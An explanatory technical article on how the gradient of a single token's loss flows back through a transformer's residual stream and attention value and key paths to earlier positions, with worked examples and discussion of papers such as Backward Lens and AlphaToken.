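# How the gradient of one token's loss spreads over earlier positions and components in a transformer

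## What a gradient is and how a transformer passes one back

A transformer language model reads a sequence of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation computes how sensitive a prediction's error is to each number inside the model, and these sensitivities together make up the gradient. A prediction late in a text depends on what the model computed at earlier words, so its gradient flows back to those words along the connections that carried their information forward. Researchers use this gradient to score which words of a prompt mattered and to choose which part of a model to edit, and some methods assume that most of it can be ignored. Whether these uses are justified depends on where the gradient goes and how much of it gets there.

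### The parts of a transformer

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Small GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model still used as the textbook example, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of learned numbers, in a table. This vector has 768 numbers in small GPT-2 and, according to *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (Serret, 2026), 8,192 in Meta's Llama 3 70B.

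The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. The stream is called residual because a layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains. After any number of layers, the vector at a position is therefore the embedding plus every update so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a formal proposition, and also says that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. Each layer makes two kinds of update, one from attention and one from a small network called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

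Attention moves information between positions. It works in parallel units called heads, and in each head three weight matrices turn the vector at every position into a query, a key and a value. Serret compares the arrangement to a database, where a query finds the entry with the matching key and returns its value. In attention the match is a matter of degree. Call the position whose prediction is under study the target position, T, and an earlier position the source position, s. The head scores the pair by a dot product,

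score(T, s) = q(T) · k(s) / √m,

where m is the length of the query and the division keeps the scores from growing with that length. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The head's output at T is the average of the values under those weights, and a further matrix maps the outputs of all heads back into the residual stream.

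A position must not draw on tokens that come after it, or the model could read the answer it is supposed to predict. A causal mask prevents this by setting the scores of later positions to −∞ before the softmax, so that their weights come out as exactly zero. Multiplying those scores by zero would not be enough, because e⁰ is 1 and the later tokens would still get some weight. (The mask appears in that form in Boué (2025), in *Deep learning for pedestrians*, an otherwise careful derivation by hand of every gradient in a one-block GPT-2, so anyone coding from it should use Serret's −∞ instead.)

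The MLP processes each position separately. In GPT-2 small, it expands the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and contracts the result back to 768. Attention is therefore the only way for one token's vector to affect another's, and the only way for gradient to pass between positions. The mask prevents later positions from affecting earlier ones, so the gradient from a prediction reaches only its own position and earlier ones.

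Normalisation keeps the vectors at a workable scale. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and shift. RMSNorm takes less compute because it only divides by the root mean square and applies a gain. Many models use a layout called pre-norm, which normalises the input of each attention or MLP unit but not the residual stream, so the gradient can pass back through the additions without going through a normalisation step. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) uses pre-norm test models with RMSNorm and a gated MLP called SwiGLU. Some recent models, such as Gemma 3, normalise both the input and the output of each unit.

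All positions share one set of weights. The same query matrix acts on the third token and the three-hundredth, so a change made to benefit one also affects the other.

The last matrix turns the final vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token.

### The loss

The correct prediction at each position is the next token in the text. If each word in "The cat sat down" is one token, the model should predict "cat" at position 1, "sat" at position 2 and "down" at position 3. A sequence of n tokens therefore gives n − 1 predictions to score.

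The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Only the correct token's probability appears in the formula, but the other tokens' probabilities affect the loss indirectly because all the probabilities must add up to one.

### The chain rule and the backward vector

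A derivative is the rate at which an output changes as one input changes. The chain rule gives the derivative of a calculation with several steps as the product of the steps' derivatives.

Suppose a model has a single weight w = 2 and a single input x = 3, and its output should be 10. Its actual output is z = wx = 6. We use a squared loss to keep the arithmetic easy, so L = (z − 10)² = 16. Working backwards from the loss, the derivative of L with respect to z is 2(z − 10) = −8. The derivative of z with respect to w is x = 3, so the derivative of L with respect to w is −8 × 3 = −24. The derivative of z with respect to x is w = 2, so the derivative of L with respect to x is −8 × 2 = −16.

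If w rises from 2 to 2.01, z becomes 6.03 and the loss L falls from 16 to 15.76. That drop of 0.24 is 24 times the change in w, which matches the gradient of −24. Training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weight. With a multiple of 0.01, w moves to 2.24 and the loss drops from 16 to 10.76.

We used the −8 to calculate both derivatives, and this kind of reuse makes backpropagation efficient. If an earlier step had produced x, we would use the −16 to calculate that step's derivatives in the same way, and so on back to the first layer. One pass from the loss to the input therefore finds every derivative.

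In a transformer, z is a vector. The backward vector, δ, is the derivative of the loss with respect to an activation (any vector the model computes along the way) at one position and layer. It has one slope for each entry of the activation. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) uses its technical name, the vector-Jacobian product, and compares it to a hidden state of the backward pass. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output of a step with respect to every input. Backpropagation rarely needs to write out that table, because it needs only the table's product with the δ that has already arrived. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, this product is δ times the transpose of W, the vector version of −8 × 2.

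Two further rules cover most of what a transformer does to a backward vector. Where one activation feeds several later steps, the gradients that come back from them add. And where a layer adds its output to its input, as every layer does in the residual stream, the backward vector passes through the addition unchanged and picks up a second term from the layer's own calculation:

δ before the layer = δ after the layer + (δ after the layer, sent back through the layer).

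Katz and colleagues conclude that, leaving normalisation aside, the vector that starts the backward pass travels back along the residual stream at the position making the prediction and forms part of the gradient that every MLP there receives, however deep the model. Earlier positions receive gradient only through attention, whose derivatives need separate treatment.

### Where the gradient starts

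The backward pass begins at the logits, and there the gradient has a very simple form. The derivation in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) takes only a few lines. Write z for the logits and c for the correct token. The loss is

L = −log p(c) = −z(c) + log Σ exp z(k),

with the sum over the whole vocabulary. The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit z(k) is exp z(k) divided by the sum, which is p(k) itself. The first term contributes −1 at the correct token and nothing elsewhere. So the gradient is the predicted probabilities, minus 1 at the correct token.

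With a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, suppose the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the correct token is B.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| B (correct) | 1 | 0.245 | −0.755 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The loss is −log 0.245 = 1.41. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises B's logit and lowers the other two, A's much more than C's because the model gave A more probability. The entries sum to zero here, as they do for any vocabulary. A confident correct prediction produces little gradient anywhere in the network. If the model had given B a probability of 0.99, for example, B's entry would have been only −0.01.

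One more step takes the gradient from the logits to the final vector h, as it enters the last matrix. Each token has its own row in that matrix, and its logit is the dot product of its row with h. The backward vector at h is then the sum of all the rows, each multiplied by its entry in the gradient. Let h be (2, 1) and the rows be (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (−1, 2) for C, which give the logits above. The sum is

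0.665 × (1, 0) − 0.755 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (−1, 2) = (0.575, −0.575).

A small step against the gradient lowers the first coordinate of h and raises the second, which moves h away from A and towards B. Katz and colleagues describe the starting vector in the general case as a weighted sum of token embeddings, dominated by the correct token, which is the only one with a negative coefficient.

### One loss and the summed loss

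Everything so far concerns one prediction. Training does not work on one prediction at a time. It uses the summed loss, which adds the losses of all positions in the sequence. (Monea and colleagues write it as an average, which divides every gradient by the same constant and changes nothing else.)

The two give different gradients at the same activation. In "The cat sat down", the loss for "down" arises at position 3 and sends gradient to positions 1, 2 and 3. To study that loss alone, one starts the backward pass with a nonzero vector at position 3 only. Under the summed loss the backward pass starts from all three positions at once, and the vector for "The" collects gradient from the losses for "cat", "sat" and "down". In symbols, with ℓ(j) for the loss at position j and h(s) for the activation at position s,

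gradient of the summed loss at h(s) = ∂ℓ(s)/∂h(s) + Σ ∂ℓ(j)/∂h(s), over all j later than s.

The first term comes from the position's own prediction and the rest from later ones. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, separate these two parts for a chosen position and layer. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, arrange the corresponding sum for the weights as a triangle, with one entry for each pair of a position and a loss at that position or later. A document of 4,096 tokens, the context length that Monea and colleagues train on, has 4,095 losses and about 8.4 million such pairs. Only one pair in 2,048 joins a position to its own loss. These counts don't measure how much gradient each pair carries, and most pairs could carry very little.

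Gradients have signs, so the terms can also cancel. If one later loss has a slope of 0.5 along some direction of h(s) and another has −0.4, the summed loss has a slope of only 0.1, even though each prediction is quite sensitive to that activation. We therefore can't use the summed loss to measure how strongly any one prediction depends on an earlier token, or use one prediction to measure what training as a whole does to that token's vector.

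### Three quantities that go by the name of credit

The "credit" an earlier token gets for a prediction can mean any of three quantities. If x stands for the activation at an earlier position, the toy model with w = 2, x = 3 and a loss of 16 contains all three.

| Quantity | Question it answers | In the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient at an activation | How steeply does the loss change per unit of movement in this activation? | 16 |
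| Position contribution: the position's input times its backward vector | How much does this position add to the gradient that updates a weight matrix? | 3 × −8 = −24 |
| Estimated effect: the gradient times a specified change in the activation | Roughly how much would the loss change if this activation took some other given value? | for x = 3.5: −16 × 0.5 = −8 |

The loss can be very sensitive to x at a position that contributes nothing to the gradient of w. If x is 0, the gradient at x grows to −40, but the position's contribution is 0 × −20 = 0. The size of the gradient also depends on the units of the activation. If x were ten times larger and w ten times smaller, the model would compute the same output, but the gradient at x would shrink to a tenth. The estimated effect of the equivalent change in x, now ten times larger, would stay the same. Comparing raw gradient sizes between layers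 or tokens whose activations differ in scale can therefore be misleading.

The estimated effect, which is the basis of a method called attribution patching, has its own weakness because it extends a straight line from the current point. For x = 3.5, the estimate of −8 is close to the true change of −7. For x = 6, the estimate is −48, while the true change is −12. A drop of 48 is impossible because the loss starts at 16 and cannot go below zero. A gradient is accurate for very small changes, but replacing one token's activation with another's is often not a small change.

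## The routes from one prediction back to earlier tokens

The gradient flows backward through the residual stream at the target position, and at each attention layer part of it can pass to earlier tokens. An earlier token affects a head's output through the content the head copies from it and through how strongly the head attends to it. Gradient flows back along both paths, and the same tokens can rank quite differently on one path than on the other.

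### One attention head

Take a single head at the target position T. Write a(T, s) for the attention weight that T gives to position s, and v(s) for the value there. The head's output is

y = Σ a(T, s) v(s), over all s up to T.

Let g be the backward vector at y. (It is the δ of the residual stream, sent back through the matrix that maps the head's output into the stream.)

The value path takes one multiplication. When v(s) moves by a small amount, y moves by a(T, s) times that amount, so

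gradient at v(s) = a(T, s) g.

Each source position's value receives the same gradient vector, scaled by that position's attention weight. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) calls attention weights "two-way routers" because the weight that scales a value in the forward pass also scales its gradient in the backward pass.

The key path takes three steps. Raising the weight a(T, s) on its own would add more of v(s) to the output, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is g · v(s). But the weights have to add up to one, and a higher score for s takes weight away from every other position. The derivative of the softmax accounts for this. When score(T, s) rises, a(T, s) changes at the rate a(T, s)(1 − a(T, s)), and the weight of any other position j changes at the rate −a(T, j) a(T, s). Multiplying each rate by g · v(j) and adding over all positions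 gives

gradient at score(T, s) = a(T, s) g · (v(s) − y).

A higher score pulls the output towards v(s), and this gradient measures how the loss changes along that pull. The score itself is q(T) · k(s) / √m, with m the length of the query, so the last step multiplies by q(T) / √m:

gradient at k(s) = a(T, s) g · (v(s) − y) q(T) / √m.

The query also receives a gradient, which is the sum over all s of each score's gradient times k(s) / √m. This gradient stays at T, because T's own vector produced the query. Chen and colleagues prove that it is exactly zero for the first token in a text. That token can attend only to itself, so y equals its own value whatever the score is.

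Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the same formulas and read the difference between v(s) and y as an "advantage", a reinforcement learning term for how much better one option is than the current average. Training raises the score of a position whose value would lower the loss more than the current mix does. That position then gets more attention weight, so its value receives more gradient at the next step, and Agarwal and colleagues argue that this feedback makes heads specialise. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) proves that the score gradient has exactly the form of a standard policy update in reinforcement learning.

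These formulas are exact, and training software computes them directly. *FlashAttention* (2022), a widely used algorithm that avoids storing the full table of attention weights, uses this form of the score gradient. So does *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026), which adapts the algorithm to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

### A worked example

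Suppose T attends to three earlier tokens with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and gives itself no weight. To keep the arithmetic short, let each value be a single number: 1, 3 and −2. The output is

y = 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.1.

Let g = −0.5, which means that the loss falls by 0.5 for each unit that y rises.

| Token | Attention weight | Value | Gradient at the value | Value minus y | Gradient at the score |
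|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | −0.35 | −0.1 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3 | −0.10 | 1.9 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −2 | −0.05 | −3.1 | 0.155 |

Token 1 has the largest gradient on the value path because it receives the most attention. Its gradient on the key path is the smallest in magnitude, because its value is so close to the average that attending to it more would hardly move the output. Token 2 has the largest key-path gradient in magnitude, since its value is well above the average and the loss falls as y rises. Token 3 has the smallest gradient on the value path but the second largest in magnitude on the key path. Its key-path gradient is positive, so the loss would fall if T attended to it less.

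We can check the gradient for token 2's score by raising that score by 0.1. The weights become 0.686, 0.216 and 0.098, and y rises from 1.1 to 1.139. Because the slope of the loss with respect to y is −0.5, the loss falls by 0.0196, close to the 0.019 that the gradient predicts.

The three score gradients sum to zero, as they do for any head and any prediction, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The value gradients don't have to sum to zero. In this example they all have the same sign, and with vector values they would all be positive multiples of g.

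Attention weights therefore show fairly well how one head divides its gradient among tokens along the value path, but they are a poor guide to the key path. Ranking the tokens by attention gives the order 1, 2, 3, while ranking them by the size of the score gradient gives 2, 3, 1.

### What reaches the source position

A source position computes its key and its value from the same vector. The key's gradient goes back through the key matrix and the value's through the value matrix, and the two results add at that vector. The sum then goes back through the normalisation step, which shrinks it where the residual vector is large, and is added to the gradient in the residual stream.

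Which path carries the larger gradient depends on the query and on the two matrices. In the example, a query of 2 with m = 1 would give key gradients of 0.07, −0.38 and 0.31. At tokens 2 and 3, these are several times larger in magnitude than the value gradients. With a query of 0.2, the key gradients would be a tenth as large, and the value gradients would be larger at all three tokens.

Chen and colleagues measured both paths in models they trained and in public ones such as Llama-3.1-8B. At the first token, the gradient at the value was several times larger than the gradient at the key. This is only limited evidence about a single prediction, because they used the summed loss, under which the gradients from many queries add up at the first token. They also compared the gradients before the key and value matrices had rescaled them. The balance at an ordinary token could differ.

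The formulas also limit the directions that gradient can take. On the value path, a head sends every source position a multiple of the same vector. On the key path, it sends a multiple of a second vector, which depends on T's query. So before normalisation, the gradient a head sends to all earlier positions spans at most two directions. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, so one prediction's gradient leaves T in the last layer along at most 24 directions in a 768-dimensional space. Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the key-path direction changes from one source position to the next.

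Some models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. The backward pass must sum the key and value gradients over the heads that share them, as *FlashAttention-2* (2023) describes. If two heads produce gradients for a shared key that point in opposite directions, those gradients can cancel.

### Routes through several layers

A real model stacks many such layers. At each one, part of the backward vector stays at its position, through the residual connection, the MLP, the query or the position's attention to itself, and part can move to earlier positions through their values and keys. The part that moved can move again in the next layer down. The gradient that reaches a token is the sum over all the routes that end there.

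In a two-layer model, gradient from a prediction at token 4 can reach the input at token 1 by four sequences of positions. As a numerical example, we use a toy model with one head per layer and no MLP or normalisation. Its attention weights are held fixed, so gradient flows only through the value path, and its value and output matrices pass vectors through unchanged. In layer 2, token 4 attends to tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4 with weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In layer 1, tokens 2, 3 and 4 attend to token 1 with weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and token 1 attends only to itself.

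| Positions, from the top down | In layer 2 | In layer 1 | Share of the starting vector that arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 → 4 → 1 | stays at 4 | moves to 1 | 1.3 × 0.2 = 0.26 |
| 4 → 3 → 1 | moves to 3 | moves to 1 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| 4 → 2 → 1 | moves to 2 | moves to 1 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 |
| 4 → 1 → 1 | moves to 1 | stays at 1 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.80 |

Staying at the same position multiplies the vector by 1, from the residual connection, plus the position's attention to itself. The total is 1.22 times the vector that started at token 4. This multiple can exceed 1 because the residual connection passes on a full copy of the vector and attention adds more.

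The number of routes, counted as sequences of positions, grows very quickly with depth and distance. In a 12-layer model such as small GPT-2, there are 364 routes between two tokens three places apart, and about 470 trillion between two tokens a hundred places apart. At each layer, backpropagation adds up the gradients arriving at each position and passes the sum to the layer below, so the amount of computation grows with the number of layers, not the number of routes.

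The contributions of different routes can be added because the gradient is signed and linear. To avoid double-counting a stretch shared by two routes, some methods for tracing influence through attention compute a maximum flow through the network instead, treating attention weights as capacities. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a signed, locally linear quantity needs no such correction, and that a maximum flow measures how much could pass along a route rather than how much arrives.

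Early tokens have more routes to the final token than late ones do. This inflates scores that are built from attention weights and sum over all routes, because attention weights are never negative and every extra route raises the total. *RIFT* (2026) finds that the number of routes makes such scores misleading, and rates each token by its single strongest route instead. In a gradient, the contributions from different routes can cancel, so a token with trillions of routes may still receive almost no gradient.

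Wu and colleagues write the sum in a general form. For a source position s and a target T, with h(i) for the hidden states at position i and θ(s) for the weights as used at s,

∂output(T)/∂θ(s) = Σ [∂output(T)/∂h(iᵣ)] · [∂h(iᵣ)/∂h(iᵣ₋₁)] ⋯ [∂h(i₂)/∂h(i₁)] · [∂h(s)/∂θ(s)],

where the sum runs over all rising sequences s = i₁ < i₂ < … < iᵣ < T. (The formula in the paper has the indices of the product off by one.) Multiplying on the left by the derivative of the loss with respect to the output gives the gradient.

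This sum groups the routes by the positions they visit and ignores the layer in which each move happens. From token 4 to token 1 it also has four terms, but different ones: directly to 1, through 3, through 2, and through both. In the two-layer model, the first term covers two rows of the table, since the single move can happen in either layer. The last term is zero in that model because its three moves need three layers. Wu and colleagues block these routes during training with a stop-gradient on the hidden states of earlier positions, which removes every term in the sum.

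What a token's embedding learns depends on which gradient paths reach it. *Context Staircase* (2026) splits the embedding's gradient into a direct path, attention paths and MLP paths. The direct path carries statistics about which token tends to come next. The MLP paths also carry these statistics early in training, because an MLP processes one position at a time.

### The last layer

In each layer of a standard transformer, attention comes before the MLP. The last MLP contributes to the final vector at each position, and no attention follows it to move information between positions. Its output at one position can therefore change only the prediction made at that position, so the loss at position T has a derivative of exactly zero with respect to the last MLP's output at every other position.

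The last attention unit sits just before that MLP. At T it reads keys and values from all earlier positions, so the vectors used to compute those keys and values receive gradient. The last layer's queries at earlier positions receive none, because they affect only the outputs at their own positions. One layer further down, the MLP's output at an earlier position receives gradient through the last layer's keys and values.

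| Last-layer component | Where one prediction's gradient arrives |
|---|---|
| MLP | T only |
| Queries | T only |
| Keys and values | T and the earlier positions it attends to |

In the last MLP, the gradient of one prediction's loss is nonzero only at the position making that prediction, regardless of which tokens the prediction depended on. With the summed loss, the gradient is nonzero at every position, but each position's gradient comes only from its own prediction.

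The way gradient is attributed to positions can obscure the part that reaches earlier ones. When T attends to s, Wu and colleagues treat the key and value matrices as belonging to T, the position that attends, so they attribute all of the last layer's weight gradient from a loss at T to T itself. Here, a position's contribution is its own input times its own backward vector, so s also contributes to the gradient of the last layer's key and value matrices.

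### Does a single hop carry most of the gradient?

Some methods need to know how much gradient travels between each pair of tokens, and for that the full sum is too expensive. Liu, Wu and Du (2026), in *AlphaToken*, cut it down to two terms. Their method scores the tokens of a training response so that fine-tuning can skip the less useful ones. A token's gradient, in their definition, is

gradient of the token's own loss + Σ (gradient that reaches the token from each later loss in a single hop).

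Each item in the second term is a product of three factors: the backward vector at the later position after some layer, the derivative of that position's vector with respect to the earlier token's vector one layer below, and the derivative of the earlier token's vector with respect to the weights. The sum runs over later positions and layers. It leaves out any route that passes through a position between the prediction and the earlier token. In the two-layer table, it would keep 4 → 4 → 1 and 4 → 1 → 1, which account for 1.06 of the 1.22, and drop the other two.

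Liu and colleagues simplify again by dropping the key path from each hop. They compute the scores over only the last three layers and look at most 32 tokens ahead.

AlphaToken justifies the single hop by arguing that each extra hop brings another factor of 1/√m, so a route with r hops shrinks like (1/√m)^r. With m = 128, that would cut a two-hop route by a factor of 128. But the derivation above shows that the 1/√m comes from the key path, and the value path has no such factor. The argument therefore applies only to the key-path gradient, which AlphaToken discards, and not to the value-path gradient it keeps.

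On the value path, each hop multiplies the gradient by the attention weight. Any one two-hop route is therefore usually weak, but there can be a great many of them. Suppose every position spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens up to itself, and each hop otherwise preserves the vector's size. From position 1,000 to position 10, a single hop has a weight of 1/1,000. A two-hop route multiplies that by the weight of its second hop, but there are 989 positions it can pass through. For a given pair of layers, the two-hop routes together carry about 4.6 times as much gradient as a single hop in one layer. Liu and colleagues say that single hops dominate in sparse attention, where individual weights are close to zero. When the weights are small because attention is spread over many tokens, two-hop routes can dominate instead.

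Depth also matters. Suppose a fixed share of the gradient moves to an earlier position at each layer, and ignore cancellation. Of the gradient that has moved at least once by the time it reaches the bottom, the following share has moved exactly once:

| Share that moves at each layer | 3 layers | 12 layers | 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 89% | 72% |
| 10% | 90% | 52% | 13% |

Single hops should dominate within three layers under either assumption, so the claim is reasonable for the range in which AlphaToken applies it, but much less safe for a whole model. Restricting the scores to three layers leaves out the deeper routes without making them small, and it also leaves out all single hops in lower layers.

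Few studies have measured how much of the gradient moves to earlier positions. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) traced gradient-based routes through BERT and found that the important ones used skip connections three times as often as attention. In a 12-layer model, that ratio would mean about three attention steps per route. This figure is only a rough guide to GPT-style models, because some of those steps may go from a position to itself and BERT has no causal mask, so it reads text in both directions. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that routes usually move between positions only once.

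Dropping the key path has a firmer basis. Liu and colleagues show that the error in each hop is at most a constant times a(T, s) ‖v(s) − y‖ / √m. This bound approaches zero as the attention weight approaches either zero or one, since y is almost equal to v(s) when the weight is near one. (A weight near one is a case of saturation, which causes other errors when researchers use gradients to estimate the effects of large changes.) But the bound is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. The value path is also proportional to the attention weight, so when the weight is small, the bound shrinks no faster than the value path itself. The constant also contains the length of the query vector, which grows like √m if the query's entries keep a typical size, cancelling the 1/√m.

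Token 2 in the worked example shows the first problem. Its attention weight is only 0.2, yet its score gradient is nearly twice its value gradient. Liu and colleagues also plotted attention weight against the distance between v(s) and y for token pairs from training, and found few pairs where both were large. This shows that the absolute error is small for most pairs, but doesn't establish how large the relative error is.

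The paper's ablation tests whether the second term is useful. On Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned on programming problems, the full score gave an average of 56.21 across the target task and general benchmarks. Using only each token's own loss gave 54.72, and using only the single-hop term gave 52.94. Including gradient from later predictions in the selection score therefore raised the average by about 1.5 points over using each token's own loss alone. No variant included routes with two or more hops, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would have added.

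*On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) calls the set of indirect routes between two tokens their "runway", and notes that the later token's attention controls only the direct connection. The later token can attend more or less to an intermediate token, but it cannot separate the information that token received from the earlier one.

Induction heads, for example, depend on this. They let a model continue a repeated pattern, so that after seeing "A B" it predicts B after the next A. A head in an early layer first copies information about the first A into the position of B. A head in a later layer then matches the second A against the key at B, and copies B. The first A matters because it changed the key at B, so its gradient travels from the second A to B along the key path, and then from B to the first A in a lower layer. AlphaToken's approximation omits this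 route on both counts.

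## How each position contributes to a weight's gradient

Training updates a model's weights, not its activations, so the gradient that reaches a position affects training only through the weights applied there. All positions share those weights, so the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum with one term per position. These terms can reinforce each other or cancel.

### The sum over positions

Suppose a layer multiplies the input x(i) at each position i by a matrix W to give z(i) = x(i)W, and let δ(i) be the backward vector at z(i). If the weight in row a and column b rises slightly, entry b of z(i) changes by that rise times entry a of x(i). The loss then changes at a rate of entry a of x(i) times entry b of δ(i). A table of these products for every a and b is the outer product x(i)ᵀδ(i), which is the position contribution. Adding the contributions gives

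gradient of W = Σ x(i)ᵀδ(i), over all positions i.

The formula is the same for one prediction's loss and for the summed loss. Only the backward vectors differ.

Each position's contribution is an outer product whose rows are all multiples of the same vector, δ(i), so it has rank one (the rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows). A sum of n such matrices has rank at most n, so a prompt of n tokens gives every weight matrix a gradient of rank n or lower, which Katz and colleagues prove as a lemma.

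A gradient summed over n tokens has rank at most n, which matters only when n is smaller than both dimensions of the matrix. In Llama 3-8B, the residual vector has 4,096 entries, so a gradient step on a ten-token prompt can change a matrix that reads this vector along at most ten of 4,096 input directions. A sequence of 2,048 tokens can change it along up to half of them, and a training batch with several such sequences can change it along all of them.

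The size of a contribution (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is the length of x(i) times the length of δ(i). *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) uses this identity for the output matrix, where δ(i) is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct token's entry.

### How contributions cancel

Take a 2×2 matrix and two positions.

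| | Input | Backward vector | Contribution (row 1; row 2) | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | (2, 1) | (3, −1) | (6, −2); (3, −1) | 7.07 |
| Position 2 | (2, 2) | (−2, 1) | (−4, 2); (−4, 2) | 6.32 |
| Sum | | | (2, 0); (−1, 1) | 2.45 |

The sum has rank two, the most that two positions allow, but it is less than 40% as large as either contribution. Its squared size follows from a general formula:

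size² = Σ Σ (x(i) · x(j)) (δ(i) · δ(j)), over all pairs of positions i and j.

The two positions give 50 and 40 on their own. The cross term is 6 × (−7) = −42 and counts twice, so the total is 50 + 40 − 84 = 6. Contributions therefore cancel when similar inputs have opposing backward vectors, or when opposing inputs have similar backward vectors. If two inputs are at right angles, neither position can reduce the other's contribution.

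A step of 0.1 against position 1's contribution alone would change that position's output by (−1.5, 0.5), which would lower the loss by about 5. But the two large contributions mostly cancel when added. A step of the same size against the full gradient changes position 1's output by only (−0.3, −0.1), which lowers the loss by 0.8, while the change at position 2 raises the loss by 0.2.

How much the contributions cancel depends on how correlated they are across positions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) describes two extremes. If the contributions of T positions are independent and average out to zero, the typical size of their sum grows like √T. If they are identical, it grows like T. For 100 tokens, the sum is about 10 times the size of a single contribution in the first case and 100 times in the second. Grosse and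 colleagues make the plausible but unmeasured guess that directions for grammatical roles may be close to the first extreme, while directions for the topic of a text may have long-range correlations.

In the key matrix, some cancellation is guaranteed. Consider one head in the last layer and the loss of one prediction. As the previous section showed, the backward vector at every key is then a multiple of the target position's query q(T). The contributions therefore combine into

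gradient of the key matrix = (Σ c(s) x(s))ᵀ q(T),

where c(s) is the gradient at the score of source position s, divided by √m. However many tokens the prompt has, this has rank one. And because the score gradients add up to zero, anything that the inputs have in common drops out. Only the differences between tokens can change the key matrix.

The value matrix behaves differently. Its gradient has the same form, but with the attention weights in place of c(s) and the head's backward vector in place of q(T). Attention weights are positive and add up to one, so the common part of the inputs survives in full. (In models with rotary position encoding, the result for the key matrix is no longer exact.)

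### What Backward Lens measured

Katz and colleagues made the first close measurement of these contributions in *Backward Lens*. They took 100 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of short factual statements with false replacement answers, and ran one backward pass per prompt on GPT-2 models and Llama2-7B, computing the loss only from the final prediction. In one example, GPT2-medium completes "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Barcelona", while the target for the loss is "Paris".

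The gradient of the first MLP matrix had a rank equal to the number of tokens in over 98.5% of cases in every layer but the last. In the remaining cases, the rank was one or two lower. Repeating a word doesn't reduce the rank, because each occurrence has a different position and therefore a different input vector. In the last layer the rank was always 1, because the last MLP receives gradient only at the position making the prediction.

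A full rank doesn't mean that all positions contribute equally. In GPT2-xl, Katz and colleagues found large backward vectors in two places: at the tokens of the subject in the early layers, and at the last token around the second quarter of the layers. (Their appendix puts this second peak nearer the middle.) Most other backward vectors were close to zero. The Messi prompt shows the same concentration at layer 14 of GPT2-medium, at the output of the MLP:

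| Token | Length of backward vector |
|---|---|
| L | 0.029 |
| ion | 0.035 |
| el | 0.067 |
| Messi | 0.165 |
| plays | 0.026 |
| for | 0.165 |

All six tokens contribute to the gradient, but "Messi" and "for" account for 88% of the total squared length. The number of nonzero directions is therefore a poor measure of how sparse a gradient is.

These figures are the lengths of backward vectors, and a position's contribution also depends on the length of its input. Katz and colleagues found no correlation between the two lengths, so ranking positions by contribution could give a different order. The difference is probably small for the first MLP matrix, because its inputs have just been normalised and their lengths in the Messi example range only from 6.6 to 9.5. Inputs to the second matrix are not normalised first, so their lengths may vary more.

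The measurements don't support a simple rule for depth either. In GPT2-xl, the last token's backward vector was larger in the second quarter of the layers than near the top. This doesn't fit the assumption in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* that backward vectors shrink, on average, by at least a constant factor per layer from the top down.

### Imprint and shift

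Katz and colleagues use the outer product to explain what a training step writes into an MLP. Each hidden unit of the MLP, called a neuron, has incoming weights in the first matrix and outgoing weights in the second.

In the first matrix, the update either adds a multiple of the input x to each neuron's incoming weights or subtracts one. Katz and colleagues call this the "imprint". If the same input comes again, a neuron responds more strongly if the multiple was added and less strongly if it was subtracted.

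In the second matrix, the update subtracts a multiple of δ from each neuron's outgoing weights, in proportion to the neuron's activation. On a repeat of the same input, the activation multiplies this change a second time. The square of the activation is never negative, so all neurons push the output in the same direction, against δ. For a step of size η, the output moves by

−η ‖x‖² δ,

which is the "shift". At the last token, δ contains the vector that started the backward pass, with its negative multiple of the correct token's embedding, so moving against δ adds the embedding of the new answer.

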